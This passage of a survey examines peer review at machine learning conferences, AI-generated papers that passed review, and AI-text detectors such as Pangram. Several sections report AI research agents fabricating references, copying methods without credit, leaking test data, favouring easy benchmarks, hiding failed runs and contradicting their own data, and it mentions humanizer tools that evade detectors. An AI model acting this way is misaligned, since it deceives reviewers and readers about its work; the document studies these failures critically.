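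Reviewers' reports suggest that they do pay attention to substance. Kargaran and colleagues used a language model to sort the comments in ICLR reviews from 2024 and 2025. Reviewers criticised low-rated papers for their writing, experiments and methods, and praised high-rated ones for novelty and sound methodology. A language model can fix the writing more easily than the other weaknesses. If clumsy prose used to help reviewers recognise careless papers, they lose that clue when a paper is generated, and have to find flaws in the experiments by examining the experiments themselves. None of these studies tested this, but reviewers who were good at rejecting weak papers in 2014 may not be as good at it now.

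Discussion among reviewers brings their scores closer together, though that may not make the scores more accurate. In the same ICLR data, disagreement fell by 9–10% after rebuttals. It fell by 48% for papers selected for talks at the 2025 conference, and generally by less than 7% for rejected or withdrawn papers. The reviewers may have persuaded each other with good arguments, or the doubters may have given way.

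### Equations and padding

Some features of a document can impress readers without improving the work. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, recruited 200 people with postgraduate degrees through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each read two abstracts from real papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson had randomly picked one of the two abstracts and added a sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation made no sense there. On average, the abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher than the one without.

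The effect depended on what the readers had studied. Those with degrees in the humanities and social sciences rated the abstract 6.6 points higher when it included the nonsense equation, and those in a mixed group that included education rated it 13.9 points higher. Readers with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated it 1.3 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Most machine learning reviewers would belong in that last group. The readers also saw only abstracts and earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work, so the study gives little reason to think that a nonsense equation would fool a NeurIPS reviewer.

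Eriksson's result may still be relevant when reviewers get papers outside their speciality. Eriksson compares it with an earlier experiment in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychology more convincing to non-experts, but not to neuroscientists. Knowing the particular subject seems to protect readers. A machine learning researcher who builds image classifiers may know little about the mathematics in a paper on statistical learning theory.

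*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) tested the people who review for NeurIPS more directly. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues took ten reviews of papers submitted to the 2022 conference and made them longer without adding anything useful. They copied the paper's abstract into the review, repeated the summary in other sections and wrote out the multiple-choice answers as sentences, which raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They then asked 458 reviewers and area chairs who had not handled those papers to judge either the original or the padded version.

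The padded reviews scored about half a point higher on a 7-point scale. The bias was strongest when people rated whether the review covered everything it should. Padding raised that score by 0.83 points on a 5-point scale, although the longer versions covered nothing new. Area chairs, whose job includes judging reviews, also preferred the padded ones.

The experiment shows that researchers with the right expertise can mistake length for thoroughness, and language models can easily produce long text. If the same bias affects how reviewers read papers, it would favour a submission with long appendices full of extra tables, but nobody in these studies tried submitting one. The participants were rating reviews, though, and people may read a submitted paper more carefully than someone else's report on it. Conferences also limit the length of the main text.

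### Famous names

A well-known author can change how reviewers see the same research. The organisers of WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining, gave each submission four reviewers and showed the authors' names to only two of them. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) found that seeing the names raised the odds of a positive recommendation by a factor of 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. Raising the odds by a factor of 2.10 would turn a 25% chance of a positive recommendation into about 41%.

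Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted, which complicates the comparison. Those who could see names were more likely to bid for papers from top institutions, so the two groups may have differed in how much they already liked the authors' work. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by sending some reviewers an anonymous invitation and revealing a name only on the manuscript. The paper was by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Reviewers for a finance journal saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

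When reviewers saw the name of Smith, a Nobel laureate, 22.6% recommended rejection, compared with 48.2% when they saw no name and 65.4% when they saw Inoua's. Smith's name also made reviewers more likely to agree that the paper's information was new and that the data supported its conclusions. All the reviewers had the same data, so the name changed their judgment of the substance. The study covered one manuscript at one journal, and the effect would probably be smaller in most cases because few authors are as famous as a Nobel laureate.

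Machine learning conferences hide authors' names, which should remove most of this advantage. Some remains because many authors post preprints and papers contain other clues to their identity. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that could identify who wrote anonymised papers 40–50% of the time, and 80% of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. Prestige might therefore help a prominent researcher who submitted generated papers, if reviewers recognised whose work it was, but it wouldn't help an unknown person.

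Hiding names may also make reviewers less consistent. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes a comparison in which reviewers disagreed more when they could not see who had written a paper, while the lowest-ranked third of research groups did no better under blind review. Perhaps reviewers who see a famous name agree partly because of it. If so, some of the extra disagreement is worth accepting to make them judge the paper itself.

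### Do reviewers find the errors?

Some of the 2021 conflicts at NeurIPS arose because one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or earlier work that was too similar. The organisers accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a "fatal flaw", meaning an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. They rejected four papers for this reason, one of which had been heading for a spotlight. In two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

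The count of four out of 203 includes only flaws that the second committee caught. The experiment could not reveal flaws in papers that both committees accepted, or mistakes that both missed. So these cases prove that reviewers sometimes approve papers with fatal errors, but we can't use them to estimate how often.

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss by planting errors themselves, since they then know what there is to find. Goldberg and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment from medical publishing, in which researchers sent reviewers a fictitious manuscript with known flaws and asked editors to rate the reviews. Reviewers who reported more of the flaws tended to get somewhat better ratings, but the relationship was loose enough that an editor could be satisfied with a review that had missed several. For an equivalent test in machine learning, researchers could plant a data leak or a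 faulty proof in a submission and count how many reviewers caught it. The NeurIPS experiments are similar, but the researchers did not know in advance what errors the submissions contained.

An older study suggests that reviewers can even fail to notice that their own journal has already published a paper. Peters and Ceci (1982), as summarised by Tomkins and his co-authors, took 12 published psychology papers and resubmitted them to the same journals under false names from made-up, obscure institutions. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Nine papers went through full review, and reviewers rejected eight of them, often citing serious flaws in the methods. Peters and Ceci were studying prestige, and the false institutions may well have hurt the papers' chances. But the NeurIPS results show that a change of reviewers alone would get many accepted papers rejected, so prestige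 may not be the whole explanation.

The review process gives reviewers little reason to rerun experiments. The 2021 NeurIPS review form included questions about how many hours reviewers had spent, how confident they were and whether the paper raised ethical concerns, but not about whether they had run the paper's code. A reviewer with several papers and a deadline can judge whether an experiment was well designed and whether the reported numbers look plausible. The reviewer would probably not notice if an AI system had made up plausible numbers for a well-designed experiment.

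### Invented references in accepted papers

References are much easier to check than experiments, since a reviewer can type a title into a search engine. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues describe a scan of 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers. Their company's software searched for every reference and flagged those it could not find online. Staff then checked the flagged references by hand, set aside spelling mistakes, dead links and other errors a person might plausibly make, and published a list of 100 references they considered fabricated.

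Accounts differ on how many papers were affected. GPTZero's introduction gives 51, which matches the number in its list, but the heading above the list gives 53. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* uses 51, while Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, uses 53. Either figure is about 1.1% of the papers scanned. GPTZero also says it found "hundreds" of fabricated references, but it published only 100.

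GPTZero sells the software it used, and its article ends by recommending the product to authors and conferences. Goldman reports that ICLR had already hired the company to check submissions. GPTZero therefore had a commercial reason to find many bad references and make them sound alarming. Publishing the list partly offsets this, because anyone can look the references up. One research team disputed an entry, explaining that a mistake had garbled a reference to a real article. GPTZero added the team's correction, though the reference as printed was still wrong.

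Many of the fabrications were obvious. One reference listed its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", another as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and several had a row of Xs in place of an identification number. One paper contained 13 of the 100 fabrications. Each paper had at least three reviewers, so the 51 papers received at least 153 reviews, and NeurIPS had told reviewers that year to flag hallucinated content. Either the reviewers did not notice the fabrications, or some did and the papers got in anyway.

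Even a fairly conscientious reviewer could miss the less obvious cases. Suppose a paper has 50 references and two are invented, which is about the average for the affected papers. A reviewer who looks up five at random has a 19% chance of picking at least one invented reference. If three reviewers each do this independently, the chance that at least one of them finds a fake is only 47%. Checking every reference by hand would be tedious for a volunteer, and software can do it better. The scan is good evidence that reviewers do not routinely check reference lists, but weaker evidence that they failed to read the papers.

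Counting papers with faulty references doesn't measure how many papers were AI-generated. An AI system that searches for its sources can produce a paper with a flawless reference list, and a researcher who has done months of careful work can introduce errors by letting a chatbot tidy the bibliography. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, told Goldman that around half of the affected papers were probably AI-generated or made heavy use of AI.

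The NeurIPS board similarly said in its reply that "the content of the papers themselves are not necessarily invalidated" by bad references. It gave the example of an author who types a partial description of a real paper into a language model and asks for a formatted reference. The board also said that establishing what the findings meant would take much more work.

That answer annoyed Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog at Columbia University, who responded with a sarcastically titled post, *Machine learning research is not serious research*. Authors cite earlier work to support their claims, so Jessica thinks a conference should treat an invented reference like an invented experimental result, whatever the state of the rest of the paper. Machine learning researchers know that language models make things up, so if they let one handle their references and don't check the output,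 accuracy can't have been a priority. Jessica accepts that accidents happen, and mentions a friend who asked a model to fix some formatting and later found an extra, non-existent paper in the reference list, with the friend as one of its authors. But Jessica argues that by playing down the problem, the board encouraged authors to keep taking chances.

The board is right that a false reference does not make a proof wrong or an experiment fail. Many citations are included out of politeness or habit, and removing one often wouldn't affect the argument. Jessica's stronger point is that reviewers take most of a paper on trust, above all the experiments, because they don't have time to repeat them. An invented reference shows that the authors did not check something that would have taken them a minute, and it is reasonable to wonder what else they did not check.

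## Have papers produced by AI systems passed peer review?

Computer-generated papers were getting into conference proceedings long before ChatGPT. In 2005 three graduate students at MIT, Jeremy Stribling, Max Krohn and Dan Aguayo, wrote SCIgen, a program that makes fake computer science papers by slotting jargon into sentence templates. A conference called WMSCI accepted one, but only as a "non-reviewed" paper. By 2014 the French computer scientist Cyril Labbé had found more than 120 SCIgen papers in proceedings published by IEEE and Springer, and the publishers withdrew them. Presumably no specialist had read even a page of these papers, because any specialist who did would have seen that they were nonsense.

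Papers from modern AI systems are a harder test of peer review because they make sense, and many report experiments that the system actually ran. Since early 2025, several developers have submitted such papers to venues with real reviewers and announced the results. Other machine-written papers are submitted without any announcement, and we know much less about what the machine and people each did to produce them.

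### The AI Scientist at an ICLR workshop

The best documented attempt came from Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, working with academics in Canada and Britain. Sakana AI announced in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that its system, The AI Scientist-v2, had written a paper that passed review at an ICLR workshop. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues), published in *Nature* in March 2026, gave a fuller account.

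The person running the system gives it a broad topic. A language model proposes research ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and searches an academic database to rule out ideas too close to published work. The system then writes code for an experiment and runs it. It tries to fix code that crashes and tries variations on code that works. Each attempt can lead to several more, forming a tree.

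This goes on for four rounds. The system gets a basic version running, tunes its settings, runs the main experiments, and then removes parts of the method one at a time to see which matter. After each round, a language model picks the most promising attempt as the starting point for the next. The system also repeats some experiments with different random starting conditions to see how much the results vary. Then it draws the graphs, writes the paper, and adds the references.

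The system takes from several hours to more than 15 hours to produce a paper. When Sakana introduced the first version in 2024, it put the cost at less than $15 a paper. That figure excludes the time people spend choosing which papers to submit, and this experiment involved a good deal of such selection.

Sakana arranged the submissions in advance with ICLR's leadership and the organisers of the I Can't Believe It's Not Better workshop, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved the plan. The company would submit only three papers, to avoid overburdening the reviewers. The organisers told reviewers that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones, and let them opt out of reviewing any that might be. Sakana would withdraw its papers regardless of the reviews, because researchers had not yet agreed whether AI-generated papers should be published.

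One paper received scores of 6 (weak accept), 7 (accept) and 6. Its average of 6.33 put it in the top 45% of the 43 submissions, at around 19th, and the workshop accepted about 70%, or about 30 papers. The other two papers did not score high enough for acceptance. Sakana withdrew all three before the organisers wrote a meta-review, so the first paper was never formally accepted, but Lu and colleagues report that the organisers would in all likelihood have accepted it.

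The paper described a failed attempt to make neural networks better at combining familiar elements in new ways. The workshop encourages negative results, and Sakana AI defends the choice of venue by arguing that science needs places to publish failures. That is a good reason for the workshop to exist, but the system did not have to discover anything that worked to get a paper accepted there.

People selected the papers but did not edit them. Lu and colleagues filtered the output by hand at each stage, looking for ideas that suited the workshop, code that correctly implemented the idea, and proper formatting. According to the article's contributions statement, three members of the team read and validated "many" generated papers to choose the submissions. Lu and colleagues argue that the filtering did not change the papers, since without it the system would have produced the same three along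 with others, at greater total cost.

The experiment shows that the system could produce a paper good enough for this workshop, but not how often, because the researchers submitted only the papers they liked best. Even for hand-picked papers, one acceptance in three submissions is consistent with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The result also doesn't show that the AI-generated papers were worse than the human ones. If each of three papers had the workshop's average 70% chance of acceptance, there would be a 22% chance that at most one got in.

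The team reviewed all three of its papers as if for ICLR's main track and rejected them all. It thought only one deserved a place at the workshop. In one case the system credited a well-known type of neural network to a 2016 work by Goodfellow instead of to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997. Lu and colleagues also list several common failings: underdeveloped ideas, code that did not do what the paper described, weak methods, figures repeated in the appendix and inaccurate citations. In its announcement of the *Nature* article, Sakana AI (2026) says it watermarks its generated papers and recommends that others do the same.

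These papers date from early 2025, and the models inside such systems have improved a great deal since. Lu and colleagues ran their system with models released between 2023 and 2025, and an automated reviewer scored the papers from newer models higher. Papers from the most recent models approached the borderline for acceptance at a workshop.

### Zochi, Carl and the people who helped them

Main conferences are harder to get into. In 2025, a company called Intology said its system Zochi had a paper accepted to the main conference at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language processing. That year ACL received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700, or about 20%, for the main conference and another 1,392 for a secondary publication called Findings (ACL, 2025).

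Intology's announcement, reproduced in the LessWrong post *zochi publishes a paper*, called Zochi the first AI system to "independently pass peer review" at a conference of this rank. "Independently" is generous, since *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that people took part in preparing the manuscript, reviewing it internally and writing the rebuttal. Human work on the rebuttal may have mattered quite a lot, because a rebuttal can tip the decision on a borderline paper. Still, if Intology's account is accurate, a machine did most of the research behind a paper accepted to a selective main track.

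Another company, the Autoscience Institute, submitted papers by a system called Carl to ICLR 2025. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that reviewers accepted three of four without knowing that an AI system had produced them. But the first acceptances were in the Tiny Papers track, according to AI News' *Autoscience Carl the first AI scientist writing peer reviewed papers* (2025), and that track is meant to be inclusive.

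Undark says only that people contributed to Carl's papers in "varying" degrees. Sakana gives more detail in a footnote to its announcement about a rival group in the same track, which it doesn't name but which is almost certainly Autoscience. Sakana says people wrote the related work section in that group's papers, polished the language, and corrected the citations and formatting. It also says the track accepted the papers even though the reviewers' average score was a recommendation to reject. Sakana had an obvious interest in making a competitor's result look smaller, but it also pointed readers to the published reviews.

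An improved version of Carl later produced a full-length paper on using the first few words a language model processes to predict whether it will refuse a request. R&D World reports that a different ICLR workshop track accepted the paper. Autoscience told the same outlet that it wanted formal review because peer review "builds credibility" for its automated researchers, as it does for human ones. So the company used acceptances as a reputation signal.

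Developers who want that credibility have little reason to publicise their rejections. Kirgis and colleagues point out that generating a paper costs so little that a developer can submit many, announce the ones that are accepted and not mention the rest. Sakana and Autoscience at least disclosed how many papers they submitted. If we know only about an acceptance, we know that a system succeeded once, with whatever help it had, but almost nothing about its usual standard.

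*The Agentic Scientist* is a system described in October 2026. Its developers used it to extend a method for training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard procedure. People then verified the results thoroughly, edited the manuscript and sent it to ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, which accepted it for a talk in the main programme. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) says that this was the only paper submitted and describes it as the work of human researchers using a tool. The paper is closer to the AI-assisted papers than to Sakana's, whose text nobody edited.

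### A conference with AI first authors

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as first author, though people could be co-authors. The AI system also had to contribute substantially to the planning, the research and the writing. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 papers and that the organisers desk rejected 62 as incomplete. Three language models reviewed the other 253, and a human expert also reviewed the 79 with the highest scores. The organisers accepted 48 papers, which was 15% of all submissions and 19% of those that reached review.

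Authors had to state how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. They reported that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of the reviewed submissions and 14.9% of the accepted papers. Those percentages work out to about seven acceptances from 59 such papers, or 12%, compared with about 21% for papers in which people had done more. *The Denario project* (2025), a report on another research system, counts only five fully generated papers among the 48. Denario produced one of the five on a laptop.

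Papers with more human input did better, but that may not be because people improved them. Researchers who put more work into a project may also choose better questions or discard more failures. Authors also classified their own papers, and they had some reason to play down their own contributions at a conference meant to celebrate AI authorship.

The human experts saw only papers that language models had already rated highly, so an acceptance here isn't equivalent to one from an ordinary committee. Some were impressed. An economics professor called a paper on simulated job markets "really interesting" and its results well supported. Others thought papers were technically correct but uncreative, and one suspected that a paper on human writing styles omitted unfavourable results.

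### What agents could do by 2026

By the middle of 2026, producing a workshop paper no longer required a specialised system. Raffel (2026), in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, describes giving a general coding agent a few papers to start from and a generic outline of how research works. After a few hours on a machine with graphics processors (GPUs), the agent had a "plausible submission". Raffel considers such papers workshop quality. This is one researcher's judgment, and Raffel doesn't report sending any of the papers to reviewers. However, Raffel has reviewed and supervised many human-written papers and is not selling a paper-writing system.

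Raffel adds that people have used more elaborate systems to get papers into reputable conferences, but declines to link to those systems out of distaste. *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes a system of this general kind, free software in which a set of agents collaborate on machine learning research. Its developers list papers by its users that were accepted, including one in the main technical track of AAAI 2026, a large general AI conference. Because the list covers only acceptances, it leaves out users whose papers were rejected. None of the acceptances described so far came from the main track of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the conferences that count most on a machine learning CV.

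Kirgis and colleagues tried to measure the quality of an agent's research without relying on conference reviewers. They gave an agent the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. One paper was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data is given data that no longer resembles what it can handle. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a further budget for experiments. An author of each human paper then reviewed the agent's version on the NeurIPS scale.

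| Rating | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. They also read the literature well enough to impress both reviewers. Their first ideas resembled those of the human teams, but they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them within hours, and presented the disappointing results as findings. In the tables paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

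The agents also left more than half of their money unspent, and model fees came to roughly $1,000 to $1,250 per paper. They mostly responded to critical feedback from AI reviewing tools by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have desk rejected them before review.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers were not neutral, because they knew a machine had written the papers and they had spent months on their own answers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They repeated one of the experiments with an OpenAI model, saw nearly all the same failures, and plan to test newer models. Their result also doesn't measure the chance of acceptance, since an outside reviewer with five other papers to review might miss what Nguyen saw, and a person could cut a paper to nine pages in an afternoon.

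A few weeks later, researchers at Google Cloud reported a much more favourable result in *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). They gave their system 107 research problems from recent papers at leading conferences. It beat the best human result on 86 of them and wrote a paper on each success. Its average improvement across all 107 problems was 25%. An automated reviewer from Stanford passed 62 of the 86 papers (72.1%). This reviewer and another automated one both gave the papers higher average scores than they gave the accepted NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2026 papers used for comparison. However, a set of 64 ICML 2026 spotlight papers averaged 6.1 from the Stanford reviewer, compared with 5.7 for ScientistTwo's papers.

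The two studies set different tasks. *ScientistTwo* started with the problem specifications and code of papers that conferences had already accepted, so human researchers had already found a question worth asking and a way to score the answers. The system had to get a better score. The agents in the other study had to work out what would count as an answer, and they failed at this. But many conference papers consist of a better score on a known problem, and a system that reliably produces those doesn't need original questions to build a long publication list.

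The 72.1% figure is not a forecast of what NeurIPS would accept. In the "shadow evaluations" run by Kirgis and colleagues, agents sent early drafts to the same Stanford reviewer, which recommended acceptance. Reviews from other tools were far less favorable, and human experts rejected the final versions. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which compared generated papers with the code and data behind them, concludes that the Stanford reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation". Sakana's automated reviewer had a similar weakness. It approved 52% of the papers that ICLR 2025 had rejected, compared with 17% for a second human committee in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

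Another comparison suggests that acceptance depends a good deal on the system and on luck. *MLReplicate* (2026) put 37 papers from several older research systems through the automated reviewing of a conference for AI scientists, which accepted ten. The systems worked from the same set of topics, but at most one topic led to accepted papers from two systems.

### Copied ideas and flawed experiments

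Some generated papers look original because reviewers don't know where the ideas came from. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that a set of 50 machine-written research documents contained plagiarism and to look for it. The set included 36 new proposals on topics the experts knew well, four proposals that an earlier study had published as examples, and ten papers by the first version of The AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matched one or two earlier papers point by point). A 4 meant that the document had taken a significant part of its method from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors to confirm every score of 4 or 5.

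They confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. Counting cases where the original authors could not be reached, the total was 18, or 36%. The confirmed cases included three of the ten AI Scientist papers and two of the four example proposals. In the study that produced those examples, experts who weren't looking for copying had rated machine-written proposals as more novel than human ones.

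All 50 documents came from language models, so we can't tell whether human proposals would have done better under the same search. People also reinvent old methods, or borrow them without saying so. The models date from 2024, and newer systems may search the literature more thoroughly. But the systems in the study already had a step for catching unoriginal ideas, and in the system that wrote the proposals, that step discarded only about 1% of them. A conference reviewer who relied on a general impression that an idea was new would probably have missed the copying too, because the wording was different and only someone who remembered the earlier method could have recognised it.

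Flaws in the experiments can be even harder to see. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) designed controlled tests for four of them. A system might choose benchmarks (standard tests) on which its method will look good, let information from the test data leak into training, like a student seeing the exam in advance, pick a misleading measure of success, or run many versions of an experiment and report the best. In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk on the results, Kasirzadeh (2025) says the team found such problems in two open-source systems, The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, which accessed test data during training and favoured easier benchmarks.

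The last of the four flaws is a particular danger for systems that work by trying many variations. If a system runs 20 independent versions of a method that has no effect, and uses a statistical test that gives a false positive 5% of the time, the chance that at least one version appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The paper then describes one successful experiment. Every number in it may be real, but a reviewer who sees only the paper cannot know about the other 19. Human researchers do this too, but an agent can run all 20 versions overnight.

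Readers can find other errors by comparing a paper's text with its results. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes generated papers whose claims contradict their own data, including one that reported a delay of less than a millisecond when its table gave 7.9 milliseconds. In the main comparison, an automated reviewer rejected all 15 papers by The AI Scientist-v2. ScientistOne is a rival system with a built-in step for checking claims, so its developers gain from showing that papers produced without one do badly, but the contradiction about the delay is not a matter of opinion.

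Fabricated references were common in 2025, too. At Agents4Science, the organisers' software could find every reference in only about 44% of the submissions. This problem, at least, seems fixable. The ScientistTwo team checked all 1,814 references in their system's papers and report that none was invented. They also reran the code to confirm each reported number and checked that the code matched the described methods. These checks address the errors reviewers are least likely to catch, but they can't show that a result is important or that an idea is new.

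Reviewers have not been fooled if they accept a generated paper that passes that kind of inspection and makes a contribution other researchers want to know about. The ALIFE paper may well be an example, since people verified it and took responsibility for its claims. But a paper that hides 19 failed runs or presents someone else's method as new could receive the same scores.

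## How many submitted papers are machine-written, and how do they fare?

Sakana and the other developers announced which papers their systems had written. Organisers can't count on ordinary authors to do the same, so they estimate from the text how many papers are machine-written. Several have used Pangram, an AI-text detector sold by a company of the same name, to estimate whether a language model wrote a passage. Such detectors examine only the prose, so they can't show who had the idea, ran the experiments or checked the results.

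Pangram's results suggest that fully machine-written papers were rare at the main conferences in 2025, and that machine-written prose had become much more common by mid-2026. They also suggest that papers with a lot of it do worse in review, though the reason is less clear.

### How Pangram scores a paper

The chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track explained Pangram's method in their June 2026 audit of that year's submissions. Pangram splits a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text, and flags windows where that probability is above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged.

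Pangram's score is the percentage of a paper's 300-word windows that it flags, which can differ from the percentage of words a machine wrote. A 6,000-word paper has 20 windows, so it scores 70% if Pangram flags 14 of them. Suppose the authors wrote a paper themselves and then had a chatbot rewrite half of every window. If Pangram flags every window, the paper scores 100%, although people wrote half the text and may have spent a year on the experiments. A paper whose research came entirely from an AI agent could score 0% if a person wrote it up.

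Smaller windows show more precisely where the machine text is. The same paper would have 60 windows of 100 words each. In every group of three, one is all chatbot text, one is half chatbot and half human, and one is all human, so the score would be 33% or 67%, depending on how Pangram classified the mixed windows.

But a short passage gives the software less evidence. The NeurIPS chairs had ChatGPT write ten position papers and tested three window sizes on them. With the standard windows, all ten scored 100%. With 100-word windows, the average was 91% and none reached 100%. With 50-word windows, the average fell to 61.8%, and three papers scored below 50%. The chairs chose 100 words, accepting that they would miss some machine text in order to be surer about what they flagged.

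### How often is it wrong?

Pangram rarely flags text written without any AI. Emi (2025), writing for the company in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 for documents in general and 1 in 100,000 for arXiv papers. Emi also reports no false positives among ICLR and NeurIPS papers from before 2022, but Pangram had trained on some of those papers.

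Pangram's figures for its own product have some independent support. The NeurIPS chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The papers resemble position papers in style and appeared before ChatGPT. None scored 50% or more, though a detector with a true false positive rate of nearly 2% could still produce that result.

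Larger tests on other kinds of writing gave similar results. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that a newer version, Pangram 4, flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from an early control period. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found a low false positive rate on essays written before ChatGPT, but a much higher one if Pangram's "mixed" label also counted as AI use.

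Other detectors can be far worse. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors, not including Pangram, on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022, and found false positive rates from 0% to 100%. A claim that a detector flagged a paper therefore means very little unless we know which detector it was.

Pangram has more trouble with text that a person wrote and a model then edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram on 642 published abstracts from four fields. Pangram flagged none of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged 64% of them after Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrote them to improve the prose. It flagged 80% of the rewritten abstracts from 2023 to 2025.

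Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) got a much lower figure in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They had language models polish the grammar, flow and clarity of peer reviews from 2017 or earlier while keeping the content. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI-generated. When the NeurIPS chairs had a model proofread or lightly copyedit ten 100-word passages, Pangram flagged none.

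These results are compatible if whether a text is flagged depends on how much of the wording the model replaces. Karr and colleagues asked the model for a rewrite with at least some changes, and did not limit it to correcting mistakes. A researcher who asked for the same help with their English would have a good chance of being flagged.

The 3.1% false-flag rate can't be applied directly to papers. As Saha and colleagues point out, their reviews averaged about 350 words, so most fitted into a single window. If each window of a 20-window paper had an independent 3.1% chance of a false flag, the chance of ten or more false flags would be about one in nine billion. But false flags may cluster within a paper, because a writing style that triggers the software on one page may well trigger it on others. The reviews were too short to show how often this happens.

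Detectors also differ in how they separate AI-edited text from AI-generated text. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares its own detector with a Pangram model on reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. Pangram's model classed 24% of the reviews as AI-generated and 32% as human text refined by AI, while the paper's detector classed 5% as generated and 61% as refined. The correct classifications are unknown, but the two detectors' results were closer for purely human reviews (44% for Pangram's and 34% for the paper's) than for AI-generated ones.

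Pangram can also miss machine text. Saha and colleagues found that it caught 98.3% of the reviews that models wrote without a human's opinions to work from. Authors can also use a "humanizer", software that rewords text to get past detectors. After Karr and colleagues used one called Undetectable AI, Pangram flagged fewer than 4% of the machine-rewritten abstracts. Saha and colleagues disguised reviews by a different method, and Pangram still classed 92.8% of the fully generated ones as AI or mixed. Disguising text doesn't always work, but an author can test a paper on a detector first and submit only a version that passes.

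### The NeurIPS position papers

Authors in the 2026 position paper track had to state that they had followed its rule against machine-written text. The chairs were therefore surprised when 273 of 969 submissions (28.2%) scored 100% with the standard windows, up from 8.2% in 2025. To find out whether the rise was limited to their track, they ran the same software on papers from FAccT and from NeurIPS's datasets and benchmarks track, since renamed Evaluations and Datasets.

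| Papers | Score of 100% | Score of 90% or more | Score of 50% or more | Number tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 28.2% | 42.7% | 70.5% | 971 |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 8.2% | 11.9% | 28.5% | 536 |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 2.1% | 9.3% | 43.7% | 996 |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.6% | 996 |
| FAccT, 2025 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 204 |
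| FAccT, 2022 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 159 |

(The chairs' table has two more position papers than their text, which they do not explain.)

Machine-text scores rose steeply in both NeurIPS tracks. In the datasets track, the share of papers scoring 90% or more grew more than tenfold in a year. But position papers had far more machine text in both years, and the chairs conclude that something about the track must be partly responsible. One likely reason is that a position paper is mostly argument, so a chatbot can produce one from a short prompt, while a datasets paper also requires a dataset.

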